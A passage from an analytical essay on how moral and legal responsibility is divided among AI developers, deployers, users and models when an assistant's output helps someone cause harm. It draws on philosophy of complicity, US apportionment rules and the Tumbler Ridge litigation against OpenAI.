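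OpenAI has also relied on privacy in the litigation, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of electronic communications, when it asked to keep the conversations sealed. Judge Corley wrote that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She also noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the material during the month or more that the requests were pending. The province's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents about the case, and OpenAI is challenging that order in British Columbia's Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). None of this makes OpenAI's privacy objection to reporting wrong, because people who never threatened anyone have an interest in confidential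 conversations whatever the company's motives.

### Whether the Tumbler Ridge cases belong in Canada

The September motions rely on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case when a court elsewhere is much better placed to hear it. OpenAI argues that the shooting involves British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. OpenAI also argues that the witnesses and records are in the province, and that a local court could more easily compel them. The witnesses' testimony would be important in deciding whether a telephone call in June would have prevented the attack, and OpenAI could use it to argue that other people had better chances to stop the shooter.

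The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI made the decision they are suing over in California, where nearly everyone who helped review the account was based. Both sides are right about their own evidence, because the evidence of what OpenAI knew and decided is mostly in California and the evidence of what a warning would have achieved is mostly in Canada.

The choice could also change the law that applies. If OpenAI wins this motion and a British Columbia court applies its own law, OpenAI would lose its First Amendment defence. It might, however, have a stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable. In *Rankin v. J.J.* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hold a garage liable after a teenager stole an unlocked car and crashed it, injuring his passenger. The evidence showed that theft was foreseeable, but not that injury from a thief's dangerous driving was. That reasoning could defeat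 a claim over an ordinary answer. It would help OpenAI less in a claim over an account it had banned over gun violence, because the danger it had noticed was physical injury.

For some families, the amount of money at stake may matter more than any of these rules. According to McIntyre, they told the court in November that British Columbia's wrongful death law could limit them to recovering little more than funeral costs.

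## Moral responsibility for what another person does with your help

Many of the arguments that AI companies make in court rest on an older moral idea. When someone freely chooses to do wrong, the wrong is his alone, and people who only made it easier are not responsible for it. If that is true, nobody at either company in the address case is morally responsible for the attack, however careless they were about the filter. They would be to blame for carelessness and nothing more. (A company can't feel guilty, so blaming one here means blaming the people who made its decisions.)

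### Why a free choice might transfer responsibility

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the idea its best-known form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to die out when a second man, who has nothing to do with the first, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say the second man, not the first, caused the forest fire. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, the first man would have caused the forest fire.

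The difference is that the second man acted voluntarily. Hart and Honoré use "voluntarily" strictly. In the formula that *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) examines, the later act must be "free, deliberate and informed", and the person must mean to exploit the situation. This would exclude a child, someone acting under a threat, or someone who thought the petrol was water. The formula also doesn't protect people who are working together.

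Hart and Honoré thought the first person could still be responsible for giving someone an opportunity to do harm, which they treated as a ground for responsibility separate from causing it. This applies, for example, when a person whose job is to lock a house leaves it open. So they could say that the deployer in the address case gave the attacker an opportunity it should have denied him, while insisting that only the attacker caused the attack.

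Their deepest reason for the distinction, set out in the 1985 edition, concerns what it is to be a separate person. People learn who they are, and gain self-respect, partly by seeing what they can bring about without anyone else stepping in. If everything that others did with our help were equally ours, that sense of authorship would weaken. A chemistry teacher may take some pride in a former pupil's discovery, but the discovery is the pupil's, and on this view the same is true of a crime the pupil commits.

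Most people seem to think along these lines. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds good evidence in experimental psychology that people pick out causes using the two principles Hart and Honoré proposed, abnormality and choice. But these experiments show whom people call the cause of a harm, not whether they are right to excuse everyone else.

It can also be hard to tell whether a choice was free. The House of Lords relied on Hart and Honoré in a case about a man who supplied heroin to another person, who injected it and died. The judges treated the injection as a free and informed choice. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that philosophers regard an addict taking his drug as a standard example of someone who is not free. A delusional user would raise the same problem, though the attacker and the burglar in the two example cases do not.

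### Gewirth's terrorists

The philosopher Alan Gewirth used a similar principle to defend the view that some rights have no exceptions. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) summarises his main example, in which terrorists threaten to destroy a city unless a man tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth thinks the man must refuse even if thousands of people die, so he has to explain why the man would not be responsible for those deaths.

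Gewirth rejects the explanation that the son would not intend the deaths, because a manufacturer who knowingly puts carcinogens in food doesn't intend any deaths either, and is still responsible for them. He also rejects the explanation that the son would only be letting people die, since it is often wrong to let people die. He relies instead on the "principle of the intervening action". According to this principle, if one person's conduct leads to a harm only because a second person, who knows the relevant circumstances, intentionally or recklessly brings it about, the first person is not morally responsible for that harm. His reason is that the second person's act is the more direct cause and, unlike the first person's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs.

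Gewirth also applies the principle to Martin Luther King, whose critics held him responsible for the riots and deaths that followed his demonstrations. Gewirth answers that the people who responded with violence were responsible. This example supports the principle better than the terrorist example does, because without some such principle, anyone could make a peaceful protester responsible for bloodshed just by threatening it if the protest went ahead.

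Gewirth's appeal to sufficiency is less convincing. In the address case, the attacker's decision wasn't sufficient for the attack, because he also needed to know where the woman lived. Hardly any act is sufficient for a harm on its own, and anyone who treats the other conditions as background has to explain why the assistant's answer is one of them.

The principle also seems to excuse too much. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, imagines that the terrorists had asked the man only to break a promise to meet a friend for lunch. He keeps his promise and they destroy the city. The principle would clear him completely because, as Pomona College notes, it applies to all actions, whether or not anyone's rights are at stake. Gewirth himself accepts that a person should break a fairly unimportant promise to save hostages.

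He could reply that the man who kept his lunch appointment failed in a duty to save people but was still not responsible for their deaths. That reply would not help a company much, because its critics could stop calling it responsible and say instead that it failed in a duty to protect the woman.

A simpler explanation of the persuasive examples is that King was right to march and the son was right to refuse, so neither did anything wrong that could make him responsible for the later violence. If this explanation is correct, the principle is not needed, and the deployer can't use their examples in its defence, because leaving the filter off was wrong.

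### Whether one person can cause another's free choice

According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Joel Feinberg's essay "Causing Voluntary Actions" saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another to act voluntarily. Feinberg compared it to pulling a trigger. If the slightest provocation sets a man off, most of the explanation lies in his own character, and the act is mainly his. If it took extreme pressure to make him do something he would otherwise never have considered, the act belongs partly to whoever applied the pressure. Feinberg also proposed that the more "expectable" a person's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the connection with what came before, whether or not the reaction is voluntary.

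*Novus Actus and Beyond* applies Hart and Honoré's formula and Feinberg's approach to an English prosecution. A woman poured acid over her former lover as he slept, leaving him permanently disfigured and in constant pain. He endured months of treatment in the hope of improvement. When doctors ruled that out, he moved to Belgium, asked for euthanasia and received a lethal injection. His request was deliberate and informed, as was the Belgian doctors' decision to grant it, so Hart and Honoré's formula suggests that the woman did not cause his death. Feinberg's approach suggests that she did, because the man was very resilient and only the ruin of his life had led him to choose death. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent but acquitted her of murder, so Feinberg's answer is evidently not obvious.

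His trigger does not fit misused information very well. The burglar in the general-answer case already wanted to break into a house, and the explanation of the lock helped him do it without making him want it more. If only the strength of the provocation mattered, someone who just supplied information would nearly always escape responsibility, however dangerous the information was. Feinberg's remark about expectable behaviour is more useful. An attack is an expectable result of giving out private addresses to everyone who asks, even though most who ask would never attack anybody.

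Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, describes a case closer to the subject, since the only help is a true statement. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, believing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely decides to do so. In a second version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of killing him. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both versions. By "fully" he means that Stringer has no excuse and that his blame matches the badness of the result he intended and foresaw.

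The argument has two steps. First, people are directly responsible for what they directly control, which is moving a finger in one version and moving the lips and tongue in the other. Second, they are also to blame for a result if they acted wrongly because they intended and foresaw it, and it came about roughly as they expected. Both steps apply whether the movement led to the death through a bullet or through another person's decision.

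Someone might object that a free decision has no cause, so Stringer's words can't have caused Omar's decision. Blomberg answers with an example in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the only antidote. It is up to Omar whether Mouzone dies, but if Mouzone dies, the poison is still a cause of his death. Likewise, Stringer's words can be a cause of a killing even if it is up to Omar whether they lead to one.

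Blomberg does assume that people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck. Someone who rejects that assumption would blame Stringer only for what he tried to do. But he tried to bring about a death in both versions, so rejecting the assumption gives no reason to think better of him in the first version.

The argument shows that a person's free choice to do wrong does not automatically clear those who helped them of responsibility. It applies most clearly to helpers who want the crime to happen, such as someone who publishes a political activist's identity in the hope that others will attack the activist, which is one of Blomberg's real-life examples. He thinks reckless or negligent helpers can also be responsible for another person's wrong, but are not fully to blame. The engineer who forgot to turn the filter back on would be in this group.

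### Why blame does not have to add up

In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), Michael Zimmerman asks why a second culprit should reduce the guilt of the first. Bazargan-Forward's *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016) compares two cases. In one, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In the other, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake although a gale is coming, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property. The worker could be equally careless in both cases, and the damage equally likely, so the vandal's involvement doesn't itself show that the worker was more careful.

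The vandal's blame does not reduce the worker's, though it can seem to if we picture blame as a fixed amount to be shared out. Blame depends on what each person did, knew and wanted, and none of that changes because someone else also did wrong. We don't think a burglar becomes half as guilty by bringing a friend. Two people can each be fully to blame for the same killing, as Stringer and Omar are in Blomberg's case.

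Omar and Stringer need not be equally to blame. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the brutality, but that does not make Stringer any less to blame for the killing.

Compensation has a fixed total to divide because there is a fixed loss to repair. If the woman's injuries cost her $600,000, she can't collect the full amount from both her attacker and the deployer. A court might divide the sum by making him pay $400,000 and the deployer $200,000. If a second careless company then joins the case, the deployer's share might fall to $100,000, but its carelessness with the filter would be no less bad.

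*Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) defends the idea that the nearest wrongdoer comes first. Abrams would trace responsibility backwards from the injury, starting with the nearest causes and going further only if there is a reason to. The nearer wrongdoers may "absorb" responsibility, and the search ends when the victim's redress is complete. That makes some sense for damages, because a victim can be fully compensated. But there is no fixed amount of blame to divide, so condemning the attacker completely is no reason to stop before considering the deployer.

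Even if the helper's guilt does not shrink, most people think the user is much worse. The user usually intends more harm and creates a greater risk of it. Bazargan-Forward adds the less familiar reason that the user wrongs the helper as well as the victim. The worker who left the keys behind can only give the vandal an opportunity, but the vandal can turn that lapse into a contribution to a theft, against the worker's will, and so make the worker answerable for it. The attacker in the address case does the same to the engineer, which explains why he is worse than she is but does not excuse her.

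Bazargan-Forward gives the example of a man who can't be bothered to dispose of his guns properly and throws them out of his car window in a high-crime area, where a criminal picks one up and kills someone. Bazargan-Forward maintains that the killer has wronged the man as well as the person killed, but that it would be hypocritical of the man to complain. Although it sounds odd to call a careless company a victim, the same would be true of a developer that released a model without testing it for obvious dangers.

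He also holds that if the vandal escapes, the people whose property he damaged have a moral right to demand compensation from the careless worker. On this view, the injured woman has a claim against the deployer as well as against the man, who will never be able to pay.

### What makes help more or less blameworthy

If another person's choice doesn't settle how much a helper is to blame, other factors must, and the helper's *intention* usually matters most. Suppose an employee of the deployer has a grudge against the woman and disables the filter, hoping somebody will find her. He is far more to blame than the forgetful engineer, though the assistant would give the same answer in both cases.

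*Novus Actus and Beyond* gives a reason for this. People are generally not to blame for results they could not have foreseen, because an unforeseeable result gives them no reason to act differently. Someone who intends the result already has that reason, so it is fair to blame him even if his plan succeeds in a way he did not expect. But a wish alone is not enough. If a man suggests a cruise to his rich uncle, hoping that the ship will sink, and it does, he hasn't killed his uncle, because recommending a holiday doesn't amount to a plan to kill.

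Someone who doesn't intend the harm may still know about the risk. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) imagines a man who is ill in bed and needs some papers from his employer's safe. He gives the combination to someone he knows to be a career burglar so he can fetch them. The burglar later returns and steals the cash. The man didn't want a theft, but he risked his employer's money for his own convenience. He is less to blame than a partner in the burglary, but more to blame than someone who didn't know the messenger was a burglar.

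A helper's knowledge also determines how he could have prevented the misuse. A locksmith who knows that one pupil in a thousand is a burglar, but not which one, can prevent that pupil's crime only by teaching nobody. If he knows which pupil it is, he can refuse to teach only that one.

The size of the contribution matters too. The woman's address and daily routine gave her attacker most of what he needed, whereas the burglar still had to choose a house, get tools and avoid being seen after the lock was explained to him.

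It is harder to say how much it matters that the helper was replaceable. Kutz (2007) points out that accomplices often associate themselves with wrongs that would have happened without them, which is puzzling if doing wrong means making a difference to the world. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting, because he chose to join the robbery. But a librarian who lends a book that every bookshop sells has joined in nothing, and the only reason to refuse would have been to prevent harm, which refusing would not have done. Being replaceable therefore weakens the case for refusing to help strangers, but does very little to excuse someone who has taken a criminal's side.

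People also tend to blame a helper more the closer he is to the harm. Closeness is often a rough measure of risk. If a helper's act creates a 10% chance that someone will attempt an attack, and an attempt has a 50% chance of injuring the victim, the helper has created a 5% risk and the attacker a 50% risk. Bazargan-Forward shows that the helper can instead create the greater risk. Suppose a helper's act has a 95% chance of prompting an expert to attack, and the expert would succeed 95% of the time, which is a risk of about 90%. The act instead prompts a bungler with a 5% chance of success, who succeeds by luck. The helper was further from the harm but took by far the greater risk, so it would be a mistake to treat his distance as an excuse.

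### Three accounts of complicity

Philosophers disagree about which of these considerations make somebody *complicit*, or responsible for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits.

Kadish, much like Hart and Honoré, holds that a free act has no cause in the relevant sense, so a helper can't be responsible for causing it. But under the doctrine of complicity, a person who intentionally helps or encourages a crime shares responsibility for it, even though the crime is another person's doing.

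In his 1997 article, Kadish asks why complicity requires intentional help when recklessness is enough for manslaughter. He finds three reasons. Requiring intention ensures that the helper is about as culpable as the criminal. It also spares people from worrying about what a stranger might do as a result of their lawful acts. The third reason is an ethic of individualism, on which other people's conduct is generally none of one's business. Kadish concludes that a carefully limited rule against reckless help could satisfy the first two, so the third must be the real basis for the requirement. Although he had done much to explain complicity in terms of that ethic, he calls it deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic". He still opposes extending the criminal law, but because of how American criminal justice works in practice.

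In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz argues that people are accountable for the wrongs in which they intentionally take part, however little difference their own part makes. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single airman made a noticeable difference, but each meant to contribute to what they did together. The same argument explains why a getaway driver is accountable even if someone else could have driven instead.

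Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how freely the helper acted, what she knew or should have known, how much her help contributed and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A helper can be complicit without sharing that purpose at all. They also hold that a person can be complicit and still have been right to act. One of their examples is the aid workers who ran refugee camps controlled by the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide.

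Another version of the address case helps show where the three accounts differ. In this version, the deployer's managers discover that the filter is off but leave it off because customers found it annoying, even though they know that stalkers use the service.

| What makes a helper complicit | The engineer forgets the filter | The managers knowingly leave it off | The assistant explains a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
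| Intentionally helping with someone else's free act | Not complicit | Not complicit, unless reckless help is enough | Not complicit |
| Intentionally taking part in the wrong | Not complicit | Not complicit, because they did not join the attacker | Not complicit |
| Several factors, each a matter of degree | Slightly, because she should have known the danger | Yes, though less than someone who wanted the attack | Perhaps very slightly, but justified |

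The most important disagreement is over the managers. A follower of Kadish or Kutz can still condemn them for recklessness, but the accounts differ over what the managers have to answer for. If they were only reckless, they would be just as much to blame had no stalker happened to ask, whereas if they are complicit, they also share responsibility for what happened to this woman. Lepora and Goodin's answer seems better here. The managers knew what kind of person might ask and what he might do, and exposed women like her to that danger to keep customers happy. She could reasonably resent them for her injuries as well as for their general attitude to risk.

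Lepora and Goodin's account has the opposite problem in the general-answer case. If every knowing contribution makes a person a little complicit, then road builders are complicit in bank robberies, and an accusation of complicity loses its force. Lepora and Goodin can reply that the degree is tiny and that building roads is justified. But it is more natural to say, as Kutz's account implies, that someone who explains to a stranger how a lock works has no part in the stranger's burglary.

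Participation is a less reliable test when the user announces his plan. A shopkeeper might sell an axe to a man who says he is going to kill his wife with it, caring only about the money. The shopkeeper does not join the killer's project in any ordinary sense, yet he is plainly implicated in the death. If "taking part" is stretched to include knowingly giving a particular criminal what he needs, the shopkeeper counts as taking part mainly because of what he knew. A company whose staff read a user's plan to attack someone and let the assistant go on advising him would be in the same position, and its indifference to the result would not excuse it.

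### Helpers who expect some misuse

A locksmith teaches an evening class for thirty years and expects about three of his 3,000 pupils to use what they learn to burgle someone. A chemistry teacher and a librarian could make similar predictions about their pupils and readers. None of them wants these crimes, but they all foresee them and go on helping people, and few people think they are wrong to do so.

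The burglars' free choice can't be the main explanation. Suppose the chemistry teacher also expects that a few former pupils will accidentally injure their neighbours with home experiments. Nobody does wrong in those cases, and it is still right to teach chemistry. The teaching is justified because so many people benefit from it, and this reason applies equally when pupils use the lessons to commit crimes.

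The benefit excuses only the parts of the help that produce it. If the locksmith can leave out one trick that is useful to thieves and to hardly anyone else, the value of the rest of the course is no reason to include it. A librarian rarely has this option, because she has to lend the whole book or none of it.

It also matters who benefits. People who know how locks work can choose better ones, so the householders whom burglars threaten also benefit from the locksmith's class and the assistant's answer. With private addresses, however, the person searching gains, while the person he is searching for bears the danger and may gain nothing. Adding up the benefits across everyone hides this difference. Even if finding old friends produced more happiness in total than stalking produced misery, the woman in the address case could ask why she should bear the risk so that other people can find their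 friends.

The justification also no longer applies once the helper can tell the wrongdoer apart from everyone else, as when a user reveals his plan. If a reader tells the librarian that he wants a book on poisons so he can kill his wife, the value of lending books to thousands of honest readers does not justify lending him this one.

It is harder to say how carefully a helper should look for such signs. A teacher who sees the same pupils every week for a year will notice things that a librarian at a busy desk will not. Librarians also have a good reason not to ask why someone wants a book, because many readers would stop borrowing books about illness, sex or politics if they had to explain themselves. Kadish's worry about burdening lawful activity applies fully here. Avoiding questions for the readers' sake is much easier to defend than avoiding them so as not to learn anything inconvenient.

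Suppose the help was justified and the victim is in hospital. In a 1978 essay, Feinberg describes a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker did nothing wrong, but most people think he should pay for the furniture. If a justified helper were in the same position as the hiker, the company that explained the lock would owe the victim compensation.

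Unlike the hiker, who deliberately used the owner's property to save himself, the company took nothing from the injured man, and the burglar owes him for everything. Bazargan-Forward's argument concerns helpers whose conduct was wrong because of the risk, so it would not make the company pay either. An argument for payment would have to rest on fairness. Thousands of people gain from free access to useful explanations, while a few unlucky victims are harmed. That may be a good reason to compensate the victims, but it applies to everyone who benefits from the practice, and it doesn't mean that the company is to blame.

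A justified helper may still owe the victim something other than money. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We expect the driver to feel what Williams called "agent-regret", which a bystander would not feel, and we would think badly of him if he got over it too quickly. A locksmith who learned that a former pupil had used his lessons to break in and injure someone should feel something similar. He could answer the victim's questions honestly and tell the police what he remembers. An AI company could likewise keep the conversation and hand it over through the proper channels, instead of making the victim fight for it.

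He should also reconsider what he teaches. One burglary gives him no reason to close the class, because he expected about three in thirty years. But if he finds that a particular lesson has featured in a dozen, his old estimate of the risk was wrong, and he can't keep relying on it. The company has better records than he does, so it has less excuse for not checking. If burglars turned out to use the explanation of a lock far more than anyone had thought, repeating it without reconsidering would be careless, even though giving it the first time was not.

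## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer, model and user

Blaming one party for an injury does not reduce the blame on the others, but the damages are a fixed sum, so a court that holds several parties liable has to decide how much each must pay. Lawyers call this *apportionment*, and juries usually do it in percentages. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) takes two main factors from the Third Restatement: the nature of each party's conduct and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm.

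Suppose the woman in the address case has proved her claims against everyone, and her damages are $2 million. The jury puts 70% of the responsibility on the user, 20% on the developer and 10% on the deployer. The user owes her $1.4 million, but he is in prison and has no money, and insurers don't normally cover deliberate attacks.

### When the attacker can't pay

Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The developer pays $400,000 and the deployer $200,000, so the woman gets only $600,000 of the $2 million. Under *joint and several liability*, she may collect the whole award from any one liable party. She could demand all $2 million from the deployer, which could then recover $400,000 from the developer. The deployer would also have a claim against the user for $1.4 million but would never collect it.

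The deployer would complain that it was paying ten times its share. The woman could answer that its carelessness was a cause of all her injuries, not just a tenth of them. Somebody has to bear the loss that the user can't pay for, and a careless company seems a better choice than a person who did nothing wrong. That answer is persuasive when the company's fault was serious, but weaker when a jury assigns a company 1% of the fault and so makes it liable for all the damages.

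Section 14 of the apportionment volume of ALI's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* applies to anyone who is liable for failing to protect a victim from the specific risk of an intentional tort. That person is liable for the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as their own. If the rule applied here, the deployer would owe up to 80% of the damages, or $1.6 million. With the developer's $400,000, the woman could collect the full $2 million.

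This rule keeps the deployer from owing less because the attacker was more vicious. Suppose the attack was so brutal that the jury raised the user's share from 70% to 90%. Under several liability, the woman would then get $200,000 instead of $600,000, although she was hurt more badly and the companies had been just as careless. That would be an odd result, since a privacy filter exists largely to stop attackers from finding people.

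Other rules fall between the two extremes. Some states, including Texas, impose joint and several liability only on a defendant with more than half of the responsibility. Others divide an uncollectible share among the remaining parties, usually in proportion to their own shares. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for non-economic losses, such as humiliation and injury to reputation, according to a chart of state rules by the law firm White and Williams.

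| Rule | Most the developer may have to pay the woman | Most the deployer may have to pay her | What she gets if the user pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| California's mixed rule, if $1.2 million of the loss is economic | $1,360,000 | $1,280,000 | $1,440,000 |
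| The companies divide the user's share in proportion to their own | $1,333,333 | $666,667 | $2,000,000 |
| Section 14, applied only to the deployer | $400,000 | $1,600,000 | $2,000,000 |

The woman might avoid California's mixed rule by suing over a defective product. White and Williams report a 2007 decision that held all the defendants in one chain of distribution jointly responsible for the plaintiff's whole loss. The 2007 rule covers cases where a defective product caused all the damage, and the companies would point out that a man attacked her. A later decision acknowledged that California's courts disagree about how the mixed rule applies to strict liability.

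Not every state makes negligent defendants liable for harm that someone else caused deliberately. In *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), the Washington Supreme Court held that a court must separate out the damages due to intentional wrongdoing, and that a negligent defendant is jointly liable only for the remainder. This approach is hard to apply to the address case, because the carelessness and the attack together caused all of the woman's injuries.

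The deployer can't separate itself in this way from the engineer who forgot the filter. As her employer, it has to take on any share of responsibility the jury assigns to her.

Adding an employee's share of fault to the employer's can change the result in states where joint and several liability depends on a threshold. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on her employer. The court added the two figures, and the total of 64% put the employer over Pennsylvania's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

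### What each company chose

The 20% and 10% in the example are one possible division between the companies. To divide responsibility, a jury would need to know who chose the training data, safeguards, instructions and audience.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) arranges the choices involved in building and using an AI system in layers. The developer chooses what the system is trained to achieve, what data it learns from and how its behaviour is corrected. The deployer chooses the instructions it gives the model, the extra safeguards, the customers and the purpose. The user then writes the request. Somebody must also watch for harm once the system is in use.

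In the address case, the training data hardly matters, because the assistant found the address on the web through a search tool that the deployer had connected. The deployer also opened the service to the general public, which made its filter more important than in a tool for a few vetted investigators. The developer trained the model to be cautious when it could have trained it to refuse. On these facts, many jurors would probably give the deployer the larger share. They might reach the 20% and 10% in the example if the developer had assured its customers that the model almost never gave out private addresses, although its own tests showed otherwise. If the developer had warned the deployer never to run the model without a filter, the developer's share could fall close to zero.

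The deployer's instructions might also matter. A deployer that tells the model to answer every question as fully as possible has deliberately undermined the model's caution, which is worse than forgetting to add a filter.

The companies can agree in advance who will bear such losses. Nguyen and colleagues think developers and deployers are usually well placed to settle this by contract, so they treat the division between the two as mostly outside tort law. But a contract can't reduce what the woman may collect, because she never signed it. If the deployer had promised to cover the developer's losses, she could still recover from the developer, which would then depend on the deployer having enough money to reimburse it.

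Contracts help less when many companies have contributed. Hilbert imagines one company supplying the data, another training the model, a third retraining it and a fourth offering the service. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Google, which had not deployed the chatbot, remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied underlying technology while knowing the risks. Hilbert suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, under which each contributor must show that its share is smaller. This would help the woman because the companies have the records and she doesn't. But a company that supplied harmless data might struggle to prove that its contribution made no difference.

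### After someone retrains the model

Retraining a model can move responsibility from the developer to whoever retrained it. Hilbert holds that when someone downstream removes a model's safeguards, the developer's liability should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise. For Mukherjee and Chang, the outcome depends on how robust the safeguards were, which also helps determine whether the developer was careless. If both parties were careless, a jury compares their fault.

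That test is harder to apply to a downloadable model, because anyone with enough skill can remove its safeguards. Even robust safeguards only take more effort to remove. If the developer was careless, it was mainly in publishing a model that would be too dangerous once its safeguards were removed.

Hilbert would let developers of open models shift responsibility to deployers and users through adequate warnings. He notes that leaving out some safeguards can be intentional and useful, for example to people whose legitimate work a hosted model refuses to help with. Warnings make sense when they reach the person in danger. But the woman in the address case will never see the developer's warning, and telling her attacker that a model lacks safeguards may make it more attractive to him. A warning could still reduce the developer's share of responsibility if an honest deployer learned from it which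 filter to add.

Suppose a small company downloads the model, retrains it to answer everything and rents it out with a search tool. A user gets the woman's address from this service, and the jury puts 70% of the responsibility on him, 27% on the small company and 3% on the developer. If neither the user nor the small company can pay, the woman collects $60,000 from the developer under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes her $2 million, the same amount it could have owed when its share was 20%.

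Under joint and several liability, retraining therefore fully protects the developer only if it reduces the developer's share to zero. The developer would have strong reason to argue that publishing the weights was not careless at all, rather than dispute whether its share was 3% or 5%. Under several liability, the developer could pay very little even if a court found it careless, and the woman would depend for most of her compensation on a company that might have been set up with no assets.

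A deployer that retrains an assistant to book dental appointments might accidentally make it more likely to disclose private information, such as home addresses. The deployer should have tested for this before using the new version. If the developer knew that ordinary retraining often had this effect and did not warn deployers, the developer would keep some of the responsibility. But retraining that only taught the model dental vocabulary, and did not affect how it handled private information, should not change anyone's share.

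### Whether the model can bear a share

In the example, the jury could not assign the model any share of responsibility, because American law treats an AI system as property, which can't be a defendant. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to injuries caused by animals, for which people sue the owner. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

Even if a court could order a model to pay, the model would have no money, and it can't go to prison. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, which might prevent another disclosure, but that is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing someone.

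People can't currently sue an AI system, but legislators could change that, as the law already allows people to sue companies. Mukherjee and Chang describe a proposal to make advanced AI systems legal persons that must carry insurance, and to hold their creators liable only for egregious conduct. The European Parliament once recommended exploring "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea, and European advisory bodies warned that it would help people evade liability.

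If a court assigned the model 15% of the responsibility for the $2 million award, for example, and took that share entirely from the companies, the woman would lose $300,000 under several liability unless the model had insurance. Compulsory insurance could fill that gap, but legislators could also require the companies to insure themselves without making the model a legal person.

#### Responsibility gaps

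The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) described a problem he called the *responsibility gap*. People are traditionally held responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. If a machine learns from experience, its manufacturer and operator may be unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do. It then seems unfair to hold them responsible, but the machine can't be responsible either, which leaves nobody responsible.

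Hilbert replies that human choices still determine the range of what a system may do. He compares the developer to someone who makes a fair die, choosing the odds but not any particular roll. If the die causes damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row, the maker can work out how likely that is and either redesign the die or warn people. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developer is responsible for the odds even though nobody chose the individual words.

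This is a good answer to a developer who says only that it could not have predicted a particular reply. It doesn't show that the developer was at fault, because making a die that carries a small risk may be reasonable. The lock explanation also resulted from a long series of human choices, and it is possible that none of them was careless.

In cases of misused information, the responsibility gap is also narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. The attacker wanted the address, understood what he was doing and is fully to blame for the attack. The problem is often that he cannot compensate the victim. Matthias's worry applies better to an autonomous agent that injures somebody when nobody intended harm or was careless. A lawmaker might still want to compensate the victim in such a case, but not because anyone deserved blame.

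Hilbert thinks that the chain of human responsibility would break only if a system could replace its goals with ones not derived from any human input. That seems too strict a test of whether a model could be responsible for its own acts. We blame adults for what they do even though they got many of their values from their parents. Hilbert himself compares developers to parents, and a parent's responsibility shrinks because the child becomes able to understand reasons and answer for its conduct. It would matter more whether a future model could understand why it should withhold an address, act on that understanding, and have anything of its own at stake. Even if a model did deserve blame, its developer would not automatically deserve less.

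#### California's AB 316

California bars one version of this argument. Since January 2026, AB 316 has stopped defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defence.

In the address case, neither company could escape liability by arguing that the assistant itself decided to combine details from several websites. The statute's term "modified" also covers a company that retrained the model, and "used" covers the attacker. A company can still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, that its own conduct made no difference, or that someone else was more at fault. The company in the general-answer case keeps its defence that explaining a lock was reasonable.

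Yao points out that AB 316 doesn't say how to divide responsibility among the people who remain once the model is excluded. If a jury thinks the model was partly at fault but can't say so on the verdict form, it has to assign the model's share to someone else.

### Where mock jurors moved the model's share

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans recruited online, each of whom judged two of four invented cases. In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

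In one case, an author emailed his unpublished novel to a few friends, although his publisher had advised him to consider view-only links. One friend, an editor, uploaded the file to an AI system to get feedback. The company trained its system on uploads unless users opted out, and strangers later extracted long passages and posted them online. The publisher cancelled the author's contract.

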